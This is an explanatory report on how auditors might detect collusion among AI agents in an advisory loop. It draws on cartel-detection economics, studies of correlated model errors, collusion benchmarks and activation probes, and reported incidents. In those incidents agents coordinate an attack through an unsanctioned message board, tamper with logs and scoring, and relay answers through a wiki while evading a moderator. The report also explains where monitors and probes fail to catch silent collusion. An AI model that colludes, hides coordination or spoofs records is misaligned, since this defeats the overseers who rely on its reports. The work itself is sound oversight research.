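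Telephone voting began to replace national juries in 1998, and Ginsburgh and Noury found no significant difference between the two periods. This slightly favours taste over collusion, since hundreds of thousands of callers can hardly keep a secret bargain. Gatherer's finding that partnerships came and went is weak evidence for collusion, because culture usually changes slowly, but some of that turnover may be noise. The partnership between Britain and France, which disappeared after 1980, had barely passed his threshold.

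Countries in Eurovision always benefit from more points, so the contest has no equivalent of sumo's eighth win. Its rules don't create particular occasions when colluding countries would have a special reason to help each other but countries that simply admire each other would not.

### Bids for public contracts

Companies that bid for public contracts can collude while appearing to compete. Duggan and Levitt describe a scheme that the economists Robert Porter and Douglas Zona found among highway builders in 1993. The companies met before the auction to choose a serious bidder, and the others deliberately bid higher.

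In 2003, the economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed testing bids for two properties of honest competition, conditional independence and exchangeability. A simplified model of company $i$'s bid shows what they mean:

$$b_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \gamma_{ij}\, c_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $c_i$ is a known influence on company $i$'s cost, such as its distance from the building site, and $c_j$ is the same for rival $j$. The number $\gamma_{ij}$ measures how strongly company $i$ reacts to that rival's cost, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the bid that the known facts don't explain.

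Bids are conditionally independent if the unexplained parts of different companies' bids are unrelated. If two companies always bid surprisingly high on the same contracts, they may have coordinated. Or they may both know something the analyst doesn't, such as that the ground is unusually rocky.

Bids are exchangeable if a company reacts to every rival's cost in the same way, so that $\gamma_{ij}$ is the same for every $j$. An honest company should bid lower when any strong rival is close to the site. A cartel member has no reason to bid lower because of a partner that has agreed to lose, so it reacts only to outsiders. A cartel that includes every bidder might pass this test, because its members could treat one another alike.

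Exchangeability carries over to votes fairly well. Suppose the parent's agent approves 60% of lessons that no other party particularly cares about, 62% of those that matter to the student and 80% of those that matter to the teacher, after allowing for the family's own policy. Its votes respond much more to the teacher's priorities than to the student's, which could be one half of a vote trade. The family might also have told its agent to trust the teacher, so an auditor should check the policy first. Unlike the reciprocity rate, this comparison doesn't depend on the order of the votes, so it could detect a bargain that both agents always keep.

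Other screens, such as the robust screens that Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner published in 2022, look for behaviour that makes no sense for an honest company. Suppose a company has costs of 90, repeatedly wins contracts by bidding 100, and never faces a rival bid below 105. If it bid 104, it would win just as often and earn 14 per contract rather than 10. A competitive company should eventually notice this, but a cartel's chosen winner may have such a gap because its partners bid well above it to make sure they lose. The argument works whatever the company's costs are, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them.

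This kind of screen is hard to apply to stakeholder agents because they have no price to raise. The closest equivalent to a raised price is probably an agent's approval of a lesson that it should reject under its own policy, and an auditor can spot that only by reading the policy.

Even good screens are mostly useful for deciding where to investigate. The review *Detecting Cartels* says it is hard to imagine economic analysis alone leading to the discovery and prosecution of a cartel, but that such analysis could help identify industries that deserve closer inspection.

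### Would these methods work on a loop?

A loop's ledger could support some of these comparisons, but the AGL has no threshold like sumo's eighth win. That threshold made the sumo case convincing because the tournament's rules created it, everyone knew about it, and it applied to one wrestler at a time. The closest substitute in the AGL is a decision that a pair of agents could change, but the agents may not know in advance which decisions those are.

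An operator could create a threshold by accident, for example by reviewing any agent that the tutor overrules more than ten times in a month. An agent that has reached ten by the last week would then gain a lot from the others' support, much like a wrestler with seven wins. An auditor could check whether a particular agent supported it that week and whether it supported that agent in return the next month. The ledger records the order of decisions, so repayment is easy to look for if the auditor knows what each agent wanted.

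The skating comparison depended on panels that changed from event to event, whereas a loop's membership is usually fixed. But the AGL continues with partial input when an agent fails, so an auditor could use an outage as a small natural experiment. If the teacher's agent stops supporting the parent's priorities whenever the parent's agent is offline, that would be suspicious. If the teacher's agent keeps supporting them, the auditor learns less, because that agent may not have noticed the absence or may expect the parent's agent to return the favor later.

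Reforms are more common in software than in sport, since operators regularly update models and change rules. Auditors can learn the most from reforms that reach different groups at different times. Skating officials introduced the new scoring system at some events a year before the rest, which allowed Zitzewitz to separate its effects from those of anonymity. If a school district updated every loop on the same day, an auditor would struggle to separate the effect of the update from that of a new term.

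Scrutiny may deter agents less than it deterred wrestlers. Match-fixing stopped when the press took an interest, but two of the three models in Cahyono's experiments mostly kept accepting each other's unverified work after a penalty and an explicit warning. A pattern that continues after a warning could therefore still be collusion.

Outside confirmation is the hardest feature to replace. Guerrero and Matter's study of US legislators has an incentive that varies (narrow votes) and a test for repayment, but vote trading in Congress is generally legal, so there are no prosecutions to check the estimates against. Agents can confess, and some write private notes about their reasoning, but a language model may also produce a plausible confession to something it never did. The sumo insiders were persuasive because they named both corrupt and clean wrestlers, and the results differed between the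 two groups. An auditor could test an agent's confession the same way, by checking whether the pairs it names show the pattern and the other pairs do not.

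## How can collusion be told apart from agents that think alike?

Honest agents can vote alike because they read the same description of a lesson and may run on the same language model, or on different models trained on much of the same text. To find collusion in a vote record, an auditor first has to estimate how often such agents would agree without coordinating. Different models make surprisingly similar mistakes, so that rate can be high.

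### Easy lessons and hard lessons

In the earlier example, the parent's agent and the institution's agent each approved 60% of lessons and agreed on 70%, although they would be expected to agree on only 52% if they voted independently. The 52% figure is based on the assumption that every lesson is equally likely to win approval. Suppose instead that half the lessons are easy to approve, such as a short review of last week's algebra, and each agent approves 90% of these. The other half are harder to approve, such as long evening projects, and each agent approves 30% of these. Both agents still approve 60% overall.

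If they vote independently within each type, their expected agreement is

$$\text{easy: } 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\% \qquad \text{hard: } 0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%$$

The average is 70%, which matches the log and accounts for the whole 18-point excess. The votes are independent given a lesson's type, as honest bids should be.

In another log, the agents approve the same share of each type but agree on 76% of lessons, 6 points more than lesson type explains. With 70% as the baseline, kappa is (0.76 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.20. Something besides lesson type connects these votes, but it could easily be a shared model rather than collusion.

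### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate agents often agree because both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Shared mistakes are more informative because a question usually has several wrong answers, so two models that keep choosing the same one probably agree for some reason other than accuracy.

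*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. On average, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random.

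Shared origins explain only part of the similarity in models' errors. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture by about 8. More accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

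Newer models still seem to make the same mistakes as each other. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and the models often agreed on one wrong answer far more than chance would produce. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Goel and colleagues built a measure of such similarity, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

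$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates observed and expected agreement differently. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The baseline $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Using probabilities prevents near-ties from looking like sharp disagreements. An agent 51% in favour of a lesson and one 49% in favour cast opposite votes, but they hold almost the same view. An auditor could try a similar calculation with the confidence scores in the AGL's ledger.

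Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose with capability across 130 models, even though they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

To apply these results to a vote, the auditor has to look at how often two agents are wrong about the same lesson, because two wrong agents always match when the only options are to approve or reject. The right answer for a stakeholder agent is the vote that its own principal's policy calls for, which only an auditor with access to the private policies could check.

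With that access, where the errors fall could help distinguish a shared quirk from a vote trade. If a shared model makes two agents overrate lessons that contain games, both will wrongly approve the same lesson. In a vote trade, the teacher's agent goes against its own policy to approve a lesson that the parent wants, while the parent's agent votes honestly. A week later, they swap roles. The errors therefore alternate between the agents, and each one favours the partner. No published experiment seems to have tried this test on language-model agents, and it would miss a pact to reject a third agent's lessons, because both partners would make errors on the same lessons.

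### How many votes is a panel worth?

Developers often have several models judge the same piece of work and count the votes. In 2026, several groups measured how much independent information these panels supply. If $n$ judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two replies was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops.

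| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Item difficulty explains little of this. Kohli estimates that ten people would supply four to six effective votes on the same sentences. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation between leading models went from 0.465 to 0.467 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other.

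Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* found a clearer benefit, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Mixing strong models with weak ones made the largest difference. The correlation between their errors was only 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

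Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If models erred independently on 4% of items, and the key was also wrong on 4%, each model would score about 92% and their recorded errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. The three leading models averaged 92%, so mistakes in the key could explain a good part of the 0.56 correlation between their errors. Such panels would then be more reliable than they look, but an auditor would still have to expect honest agents to agree often.

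Correlations of this size could account for the unexplained 6 points in the example. If two agents each approve a share $p$ of lessons and their votes have a correlation of $\rho$, they agree more often than independent agents by $2\rho p(1-p)$. Averaged over the easy and hard lessons, this difference is $0.30\rho$. A correlation of 0.20 therefore produces all 6 points, and Hossain and colleagues' ten small judges averaged 0.21. The correlation of 0.56 among the leading models would raise agreement to about 87% without any coordination.

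Stakeholder agents should be less alike than these judges, because the agents apply different policies while the judges all answer the same question. But 76% agreement can't be called suspicious until someone measures how alike these agents are.

Agents may also agree because they resemble the tutor. In Goel and colleagues' tests, nine judge models gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. If the tutor and several stakeholder agents run on the same model, those agents might all approve its lessons too readily, which could look like collusion.

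### Blocs that nobody arranged

Agents can also divide into camps because of what they already believe about the parties they represent. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulated how governments, companies and other groups respond to AI policies. In one case study, 13 agents represented parties affected by the 2022 US limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Over six rounds, each agent proposed joint projects to named partners, which could accept, reject or make a counter-offer.

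In an experiment by Le and colleagues, agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese party. When the researchers required every agent to include a rival partner, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. They conclude that the division between American and Chinese parties was "a strong default prior, not a constraint".

A simple test against chance would have flagged possible collusion. The cast seems to have included four American and four Chinese parties, so 16 of the 78 possible pairs would join an American party with a Chinese one. If the 77 coalitions had been random pairs, about 16 of them would have been of this kind, and the chance of seeing none would be tiny. But nothing in the simulation suggests that the agents had agreed to avoid the other side.

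The source of the prior is less clear. Le and colleagues gave each agent its party's documented record, goals and red lines, so the division may have come as much from those instructions as from the models' training. The camps also depended on the agents' task. In a separate debate, American and Chinese chipmakers and AI labs all argued for adjusting the export limits, so grouping them by opinion would have produced one bloc, although grouping them by commitments would have produced two.

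Agents can also make matching offers without contact. In another test, agents made 74 proposals without seeing anyone else's, and 14 of these proposals formed seven matching pairs. The agents for Nvidia and Microsoft, for example, each named the other as a partner in a US programme that gives researchers computing power. Le and colleagues use such matches as a test of persuasion, but each agent could have recognised the other as the obvious partner. An auditor looking for returned favours could mistake such a match for a deal.

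### Building a fair comparison

An auditor can start by comparing agreement only among lessons of the same type, as in the example. This controls only for features the auditor thinks of. Kohli's panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Sorting the items into three levels of difficulty explained 6.8% of that gap, and ten levels explained 13.5%. Categories can also be too fine, since a type with only one lesson leaves nothing to compare.

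To measure the effect of a shared model, the auditor can have the same models vote in isolation. Each gets its usual policy and the logged lessons, but can't see the other agents' votes or contact them. If the isolated agents agree on 76% of lessons, as they did in the log, the auditor has no reason to suspect a deal from the log. If they agree on 70%, the other 6 percentage points depend on something that isolation removed.

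Isolation may remove an innocent influence on an agent's vote. A teacher's agent may have learned from a year of objections which lessons upset the family, and it will vote differently without that memory. Isolation can also leave coordination in place, because two copies of a model that each choose what they expect the other to choose will still do so when they are alone. If a badly designed reward leads agents to break a rule separately, as some pairs silently did in Shi, Zhang and Yang's verification game, isolated agents under the same reward will probably break it too.

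Shuffling each agent's votes among lessons of the same type shows how much agreement chance could produce. Kohli did this with the errors of the nine judges. The average correlation in 10,000 shuffled versions was 0.06, and none came close to the real 0.39. Yet the judges had answered separately and had never been in contact, so a shuffle test can show that votes are connected but can't show whether collusion is the cause.

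Combining the three methods makes sense. The auditor would compare the live and isolated agents' agreement within each type, then randomly swap the live and isolated results for individual lessons to see whether chance could explain the difference. The combined test would still have the weaknesses of isolation.

### When the adjustment hides collusion

Matching on lesson type can also hide real collusion. Suppose the two agents would honestly approve 60% of short lessons and 60% of long projects. They privately agree to favour short lessons and resist projects, and now approve 90% of short lessons and 30% of projects. If their votes are otherwise independent, they will agree on 82% of short lessons, 58% of projects and 70% overall. This is the same log that seemed innocent at the start. If an auditor classifies projects as "hard" because the agents usually reject them, the baseline already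 includes the effect of the pact.

Isolated agents could expose this pact by approving 60% of each type. This test works only if the pact depends on contact or on memories that the auditor has removed. Isolated agents would still follow a pact written into their policies.

In the loop that Uchoa and colleagues propose, colluding agents could also reject projects so persistently that the tutor stops offering them. Honest agents might well agree on most of the remaining lessons, so the record would look normal. Because the auditor couldn't tell what was missing from those lessons alone, they would have to compare the tutor's candidate lessons with those from before the suspected pact, or from similar loops elsewhere.

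Averages over the whole panel can also hide a bloc. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers on some items so that judges with a common bias were wrong together more often. The panel's average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and its effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority decisions had become less reliable. An auditor should therefore examine pairs and small groups even if the loop as a whole looks diverse.

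### Does the cause matter?

Unintended uniformity can harm a loop as much as collusion does. If four agents' errors have a correlation of 0.39, they supply only about 1.8 effective votes, and the tutor may give their agreement far too much weight. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. In Hossain and colleagues' ten-judge panel, removing one cluster of similar judges corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority decisions. A shared quirk can also do more damage than a trade, because it affects every lesson that triggers it, not only the few that two partners care about.

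An oversight agent should report excess agreement even when it can't identify the cause, but it should not call all of it collusion, because collusion and similar thinking need different remedies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing different models in simulated markets did not reliably disrupt collusion, and that pairs running on the same model did not collude more strongly by converging on similar behaviour. An operator who moves one agent to another model to stop a vote trade may leave the trade intact.

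A false report of collusion could also deprive a family of a say in its child's lessons just because its assistant runs on the same model as the school's. Colluding agents may change their pattern once they know that someone is watching, so the auditor has to keep looking for new patterns. Agents that merely share a quirk have no such reason to change, so the auditor can measure the quirk in isolated agents and check it again whenever a model or a policy changes.

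## What do messages and model internals add to the vote record?

Votes can show that two agents agree suspiciously often, but they rarely show why. Messages can reveal the reason if the agents discuss a deal where an auditor can read it. For agents that say nothing, researchers have built detectors that examine the calculations inside each agent's language model. These detectors can work very well on agents instructed to collude, but they work much less well on agents that start colluding on their own, which are the ones the AGL's oversight agent is supposed to find.

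### A private channel and no instructions

*Colosseum* compared what agents said with what they did. In the main task, each agent acted for a software engineer with particular skills. The agents discussed a list of jobs, then each claimed at most one. The team earned points for finished jobs, with more for urgent ones, and lost points when an engineer was poorly suited to a job or when two agents claimed the same one.

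Nakamura and colleagues define collusion by what a coalition costs the team. Let $F$ be the team's score, $x^*$ the jobs that the agents choose in normal operation, $\tilde{x}_S$ the jobs that coalition $S$ actually chooses, and $\bar{x}_{-S}$ a baseline set of jobs for everyone else. The coalition is $\Delta$-collusive if

$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x}_S, \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta.$$

Two agents that chose badly without colluding would also meet this condition, so it helps to know who benefited. Coalition advantage measures this as the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's, where regret is the number of points an agent could have gained by switching jobs while all the others kept theirs. If each coalition member could have gained 1 more point and each outsider 4 more, the coalition advantage is 3.

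A language model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages in each conversation from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central). Each score is an average over three versions of the question. On 36 transcripts that three people had also rated, the model matched the human ranking about as well as an individual annotator did, although the sample is too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

Nakamura and colleagues then ran 19 models on ten random versions of the task, with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The prompts didn't mention collusion and described the private channel as neutrally as the public one. With the private channel, coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but the judge's score rose by at least one point in only 2. In the main text, they interpret this as hidden collusion, in which agents gain an advantage without saying anything incriminating.

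Those counts are weak evidence. If the channel made no difference, coalition advantage would be about equally likely to rise or fall in each model, and it would rise in 11 or more models 32% of the time. The counts also use different thresholds. Any increase in coalition advantage counted, but a change in the judge's score counted only if it was at least a full point.

In the appendix's significance tests, however, the private channel reliably changed what agents said, but there is no good evidence that it changed what they gained. Averaged over all 19 models, judged collusion rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19 (p = 0.25). The appendix accordingly describes unprompted collusion as mostly attempted.

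GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In a follow-up with 50 versions of the task, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). That figure is probably too high, because Nakamura and colleagues picked this model after it had already shown a large gain, and the 50 versions seem to include the original ten.

Even the rise in judged collusion may be fairly innocent. In one sample message from a private channel, an agent tells its partner which job it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates. On the judge's simplest scale, a 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Two agents with a second channel can share more information and avoid interfering with each other, whether or not anyone else can read the channel. A control in which the second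 channel was public would have helped separate them.

### Collusion on paper

When the prompts told the two agents to maximise their combined score, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and judged collusion rose by at least a point in 15. But the two measures were not significantly correlated across models. Some pairs planned to collude but then often chose ordinary jobs, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

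Pairs running on the model Kimi-K2 gained little even when they chose before everyone else, so they must have passed up better jobs. In some tests, other colluders that claimed authority over outsiders or offered them favours did worse than colluders that tried no persuasion, because both colluders went for the same job.

An oversight agent that relied only on messages would report a pair of agents for collusion even if their plan changed no recommendation. Such a plan is at most a breach of procedure.

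Reading private messages can still be useful, because a monitor can interrupt agents that have to plan in words. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, a monitor read the private channel and used the public board to report any coalition planning. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their goals more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments, which had fewer options. The AGL's negotiation agent and a regulator's agent with a veto have positions comparable to the supply agent's.

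*Colosseum* would need a lot of adaptation before an oversight agent could use it. Its measures only work if the auditor already knows which agents form the coalition. Five agents can form 25 coalitions of two to four members, and some will probably look advantaged by chance. Each task also ends after a single round of choices, so agents can't return favours later, which rules out vote trading. Finally, calculating coalition advantage requires a score for each agent, and an advisory loop has no such scores.

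### Detectors that look inside a model

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a particular property, such as lying, from patterns in these numbers. Rose and colleagues built probes for collusion and a benchmark, NARCBench, to test them.

They trained the probes on committees of four agents that discuss a case and vote between two options. The 50 cases cover 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each case runs once with honest agents and once with colluders, which first agree in a private chat to push the worse option. The probe learns a direction $d$ that separates colluders' activations from honest agents' activations. An agent's score is how far its own activations $z$ lie in that direction:

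$$s = z \cdot d$$

The monitor then has to combine four scores into one verdict on the group. It can take the highest score, or it can use the "deception split", which is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest. With scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1, the split is 1.9. If a sensitive topic raised all four scores to about 2, the highest score would still look suspicious, but the split would be close to zero. But the split assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude, and an oversight agent wouldn't know how many do.

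Rose and colleagues report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports that Rose and colleagues' method reaches 1.00 in the benchmark's main settings. For each of four open-weight models, the best method also scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which two players collude through a code hidden in ordinary table talk. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) notes that the probes were less reliable on the remaining scenarios, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation.

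Language models that read only the table talk did much worse. Claude Sonnet identified 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. When told to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones.

The blackjack result probably overstates a little how well collusion can be detected. It is based on 20 colluding games and 20 honest ones, and the reported figure is for whichever method worked best on each model. No method was best on every model, so an operator who had to choose in advance could easily have picked a worse one.

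In all of these tests, the colluders had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on other researchers' experiments, where collusion had emerged without instructions, but the probes transferred only partially. A probe that worked there would be valuable, because in one of those experiments the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

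### Receiving an instruction is not colluding

In NARCBench, all the colluders are instructed to collude and none of the honest agents are, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* checks for this in groups of three to eight voting agents, where the honest look-alikes include agents that receive the same instruction but refuse to follow it.

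Rose and colleagues' method, retrained on these groups, could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal ones. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents that had coordinated honestly in private.

A probe trained with refusers and other look-alikes as honest examples caught 86% of attempts and raised false alarms in 1% of honest groups. But the refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had declined, and the probe could have learned to detect that note. To test this, the researchers ran the same messages through the model again without the instruction, the note or the private chat. The probe's AUROC for colluders against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It had also flagged 59% of the groups whose colluders never acted on their instruction.

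This test puts the probe at a slight disadvantage, because its training data included no colluders' messages without the instruction. Some of the signal also survived in repeat tests with two other models and a code-review task, where the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Still, most of the probe's high accuracy came from detecting the instruction.

Timing can also inflate a detector's accuracy, a problem the researchers call outcome leakage. A detector that runs after the vote can identify successful collusion from the result. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option, using no other information, reached an AUROC of 0.99. The table shows how many of 1,000 attempts each detector caught before the vote, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%.

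| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option | 0% |
| Rose and colleagues' method, retrained | 6% |
| Classifier that counts words in the discussion | 20% |
| Language-model judge that reads the discussion (better of two) | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions (best version) | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers and other look-alikes | 86% |

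The probes' lead over text monitors also depends on how much the colluders say. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's secret option in public before the vote. A program given every agent's publicly stated position in every round caught only 5% of attempts. The word counter and the judge both did better, presumably by picking up on tone or wording, so 5% can't quite be the upper limit that the researchers take it to be for monitors that read the discussion.

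Many of the silent attempts also involved little actual collusion. An attempt counts as successful if every colluder votes for the secret option, and only 19% of the 412 successful attempts were silent. That implies a success rate of about 14% for silent attempts and 78% for the rest. In most silent attempts, then, no colluder argued for the secret option and at least one didn't vote for it. Some of the attempts that the probe caught and the text monitors missed were therefore of this kind.

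To test whether activations contain information about an agent's decision, the researchers gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to join. They then trained a new probe to separate joiners from refusers, which it could not do using the instructions because they were the same for both groups. The probe's AUROC was still 0.73 after they removed the instructions, so activations carry some information about the decision. However, the best version of the probe missed more than half of the attempts, and training it on more joiners did not help.

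None of this involved collusion that agents came up with themselves, so the researchers applied the probe trained with refusers, without further training, to released episodes from Shi, Zhang and Yang's verification game. The probe did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. For that kind of collusion, reading the messages works better than inspecting the model and takes far fewer resources.

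### Private instructions and closed models

Stakeholder agents would make the instruction problem worse, because each has private instructions to pursue one party's interests. A detector that responds to private instructions might flag the parent's agent just for representing the parent. Nobody seems to have tested these probes on agents whose principals have opposing interests.

Probes also need every agent's activations. Developers can record these for their own models, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. Companies that offer a model only through an online service generally don't provide activations, so the AGL's operator may be unable to probe an assistant that a family or school brings.

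The company behind the assistant could run a probe and report the score, but the operator would have to trust that company. Scores from different models also wouldn't be directly comparable. Even on the same model, moving a probe between committee votes and code reviews raised its false-alarm rate from 1% to between 2.5% and 4%.

If a probe mostly detects instructions, it also creates a privacy problem, because its score reveals something about a policy that the AGL is designed to keep private. An auditor with permission to see the policy could read it directly and wouldn't need the probe.

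### The Hugging Face message board

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had a large record of messages between agents instead of a vote record. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

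Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), or nearly 60 per agent. Oxford Engineering reports from METR's findings that about 700 of the agents later coordinated the attack.

About 500 agents used the board but did not join the attack. A LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes the recorded reasoning of one agent that concluded another agent was acting maliciously and decided not to take part. These agents resemble the refusers in the probe experiments. They had contact with colluders, so a monitor that flagged everyone on the board would have wrongly linked them to the attack. Some may still have helped with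 other cheating. The investigators could tell the agents apart because they could read their reasoning as well as their messages.

The record was not entirely trustworthy. Greenblatt reports that agents trying to trick the program that scored them also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, says that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The AGL's cryptographic links would reveal a later change to an agent's local log, but not an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

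The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they note. A commenter on LessWrong nevertheless criticised the company for imposing very restrictive terms. An auditor of an advisory loop might similarly have to negotiate access with every company whose assistant takes part.

### A wiki full of messages

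In September 2026, independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective described a separate incident in which thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German-language wiki as a message board. The agents posted about 18,000 times over six weeks, under more than 3,700 names, and passed on answers to timed research questions. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and spent weeks deleting them by hand.

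*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* statistically analyzes the wiki's public data, which contain 14,591 page revisions and 3,103 labelled agents. Several of its first results were badly wrong.

| Question | First analysis | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Did different agents edit the same page close together more often than chance predicts? | Yes (p = 0.0005) | No, less often (p = 0.001) |
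| How many revisions contained messages between agents? | 33 | 4,320 |
| How many of 5,217 deletions matched a page's revision history? | 0 | 3,969 |
| How many revisions restored a page the moderator had deleted? | 0 | 62 |

The test in the first row counts the pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within 24 hours of each other. It then compares this count with the counts from 2,000 random shuffles of the agents' names.

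In the first version, the program kept only pairs by different agents before it began shuffling. All 2,286,667 pairs were therefore by different agents, and no shuffle could produce a higher count. The result looked highly significant, but almost any data would have produced it. The analyst noticed the mistake only because the number of pairs by different agents equalled the total.

The corrected test found that 24,052 of 27,162 pairs of edits (89%) were by different agents, significantly fewer than in the shuffled data. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on. This result doesn't rule out coordination, because the test had almost no room to show an excess of pairs by different agents. It covered 606 agents, and if they had all been equally active, two random edits would have come from different agents 99.8% of the time.

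The text of the posts gave much clearer evidence. The first search used general words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and found 33 relevant revisions. Reading the agents' posts showed that they used different words, including "relay", "cohort" and "urgent", and a search based on those words found 4,320 revisions, 32% of the total. All 132 revisions in a sample of these contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This check shows that the search worked as intended, but not how many messages it missed or whether each message helped another agent.

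An auditor of an advisory loop could make the same mistake by guessing which words agents would use to arrange a trade. Reading a sample of messages first would be better. The auditor would also need to know where the messages are. OpenAI's agents were posting on somebody else's website, and families' and schools' assistants could do the same without leaving a trace in the AGL's ledger.

Two findings about the moderator are harder to interpret. At least 53 different agents restored pages that the moderator had deleted. This shows persistence but not necessarily coordination, because agents running on similar models could each have decided to do so independently. Pages received an average of 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, a highly statistically significant difference. This is taken in the analysis as evidence that deletions discourage further edits, but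 a moderator is most likely to delete a page just after a burst of activity, so edits would probably have declined anyway.

### Every unexplained zero

One of several software errors behind the unexplained zeros was that the program gave each revision only one label. It checked for common kinds of behaviour before rare ones, so nearly all revisions got a common label and four rarer categories stayed at zero. Allowing several labels per revision fixed this.

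The deletions matched nothing because one file stored page names with a prefix and the other stored them without it. After that was fixed, the program still found no restored pages because it was searching for a type of event that the wiki's records didn't use. A different field linked each restored page to its deletion. The program had also removed agents with few edits before looking for restored pages, which excluded the agents such a search should find, those that appear once to restore a page.

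One category still has a count of zero. The wiki logged these events as "probes" (unrelated to the classifiers), but the public data don't link them to any page, revision or agent. The zero therefore reflects missing data and can't be used to estimate how often agents did this.

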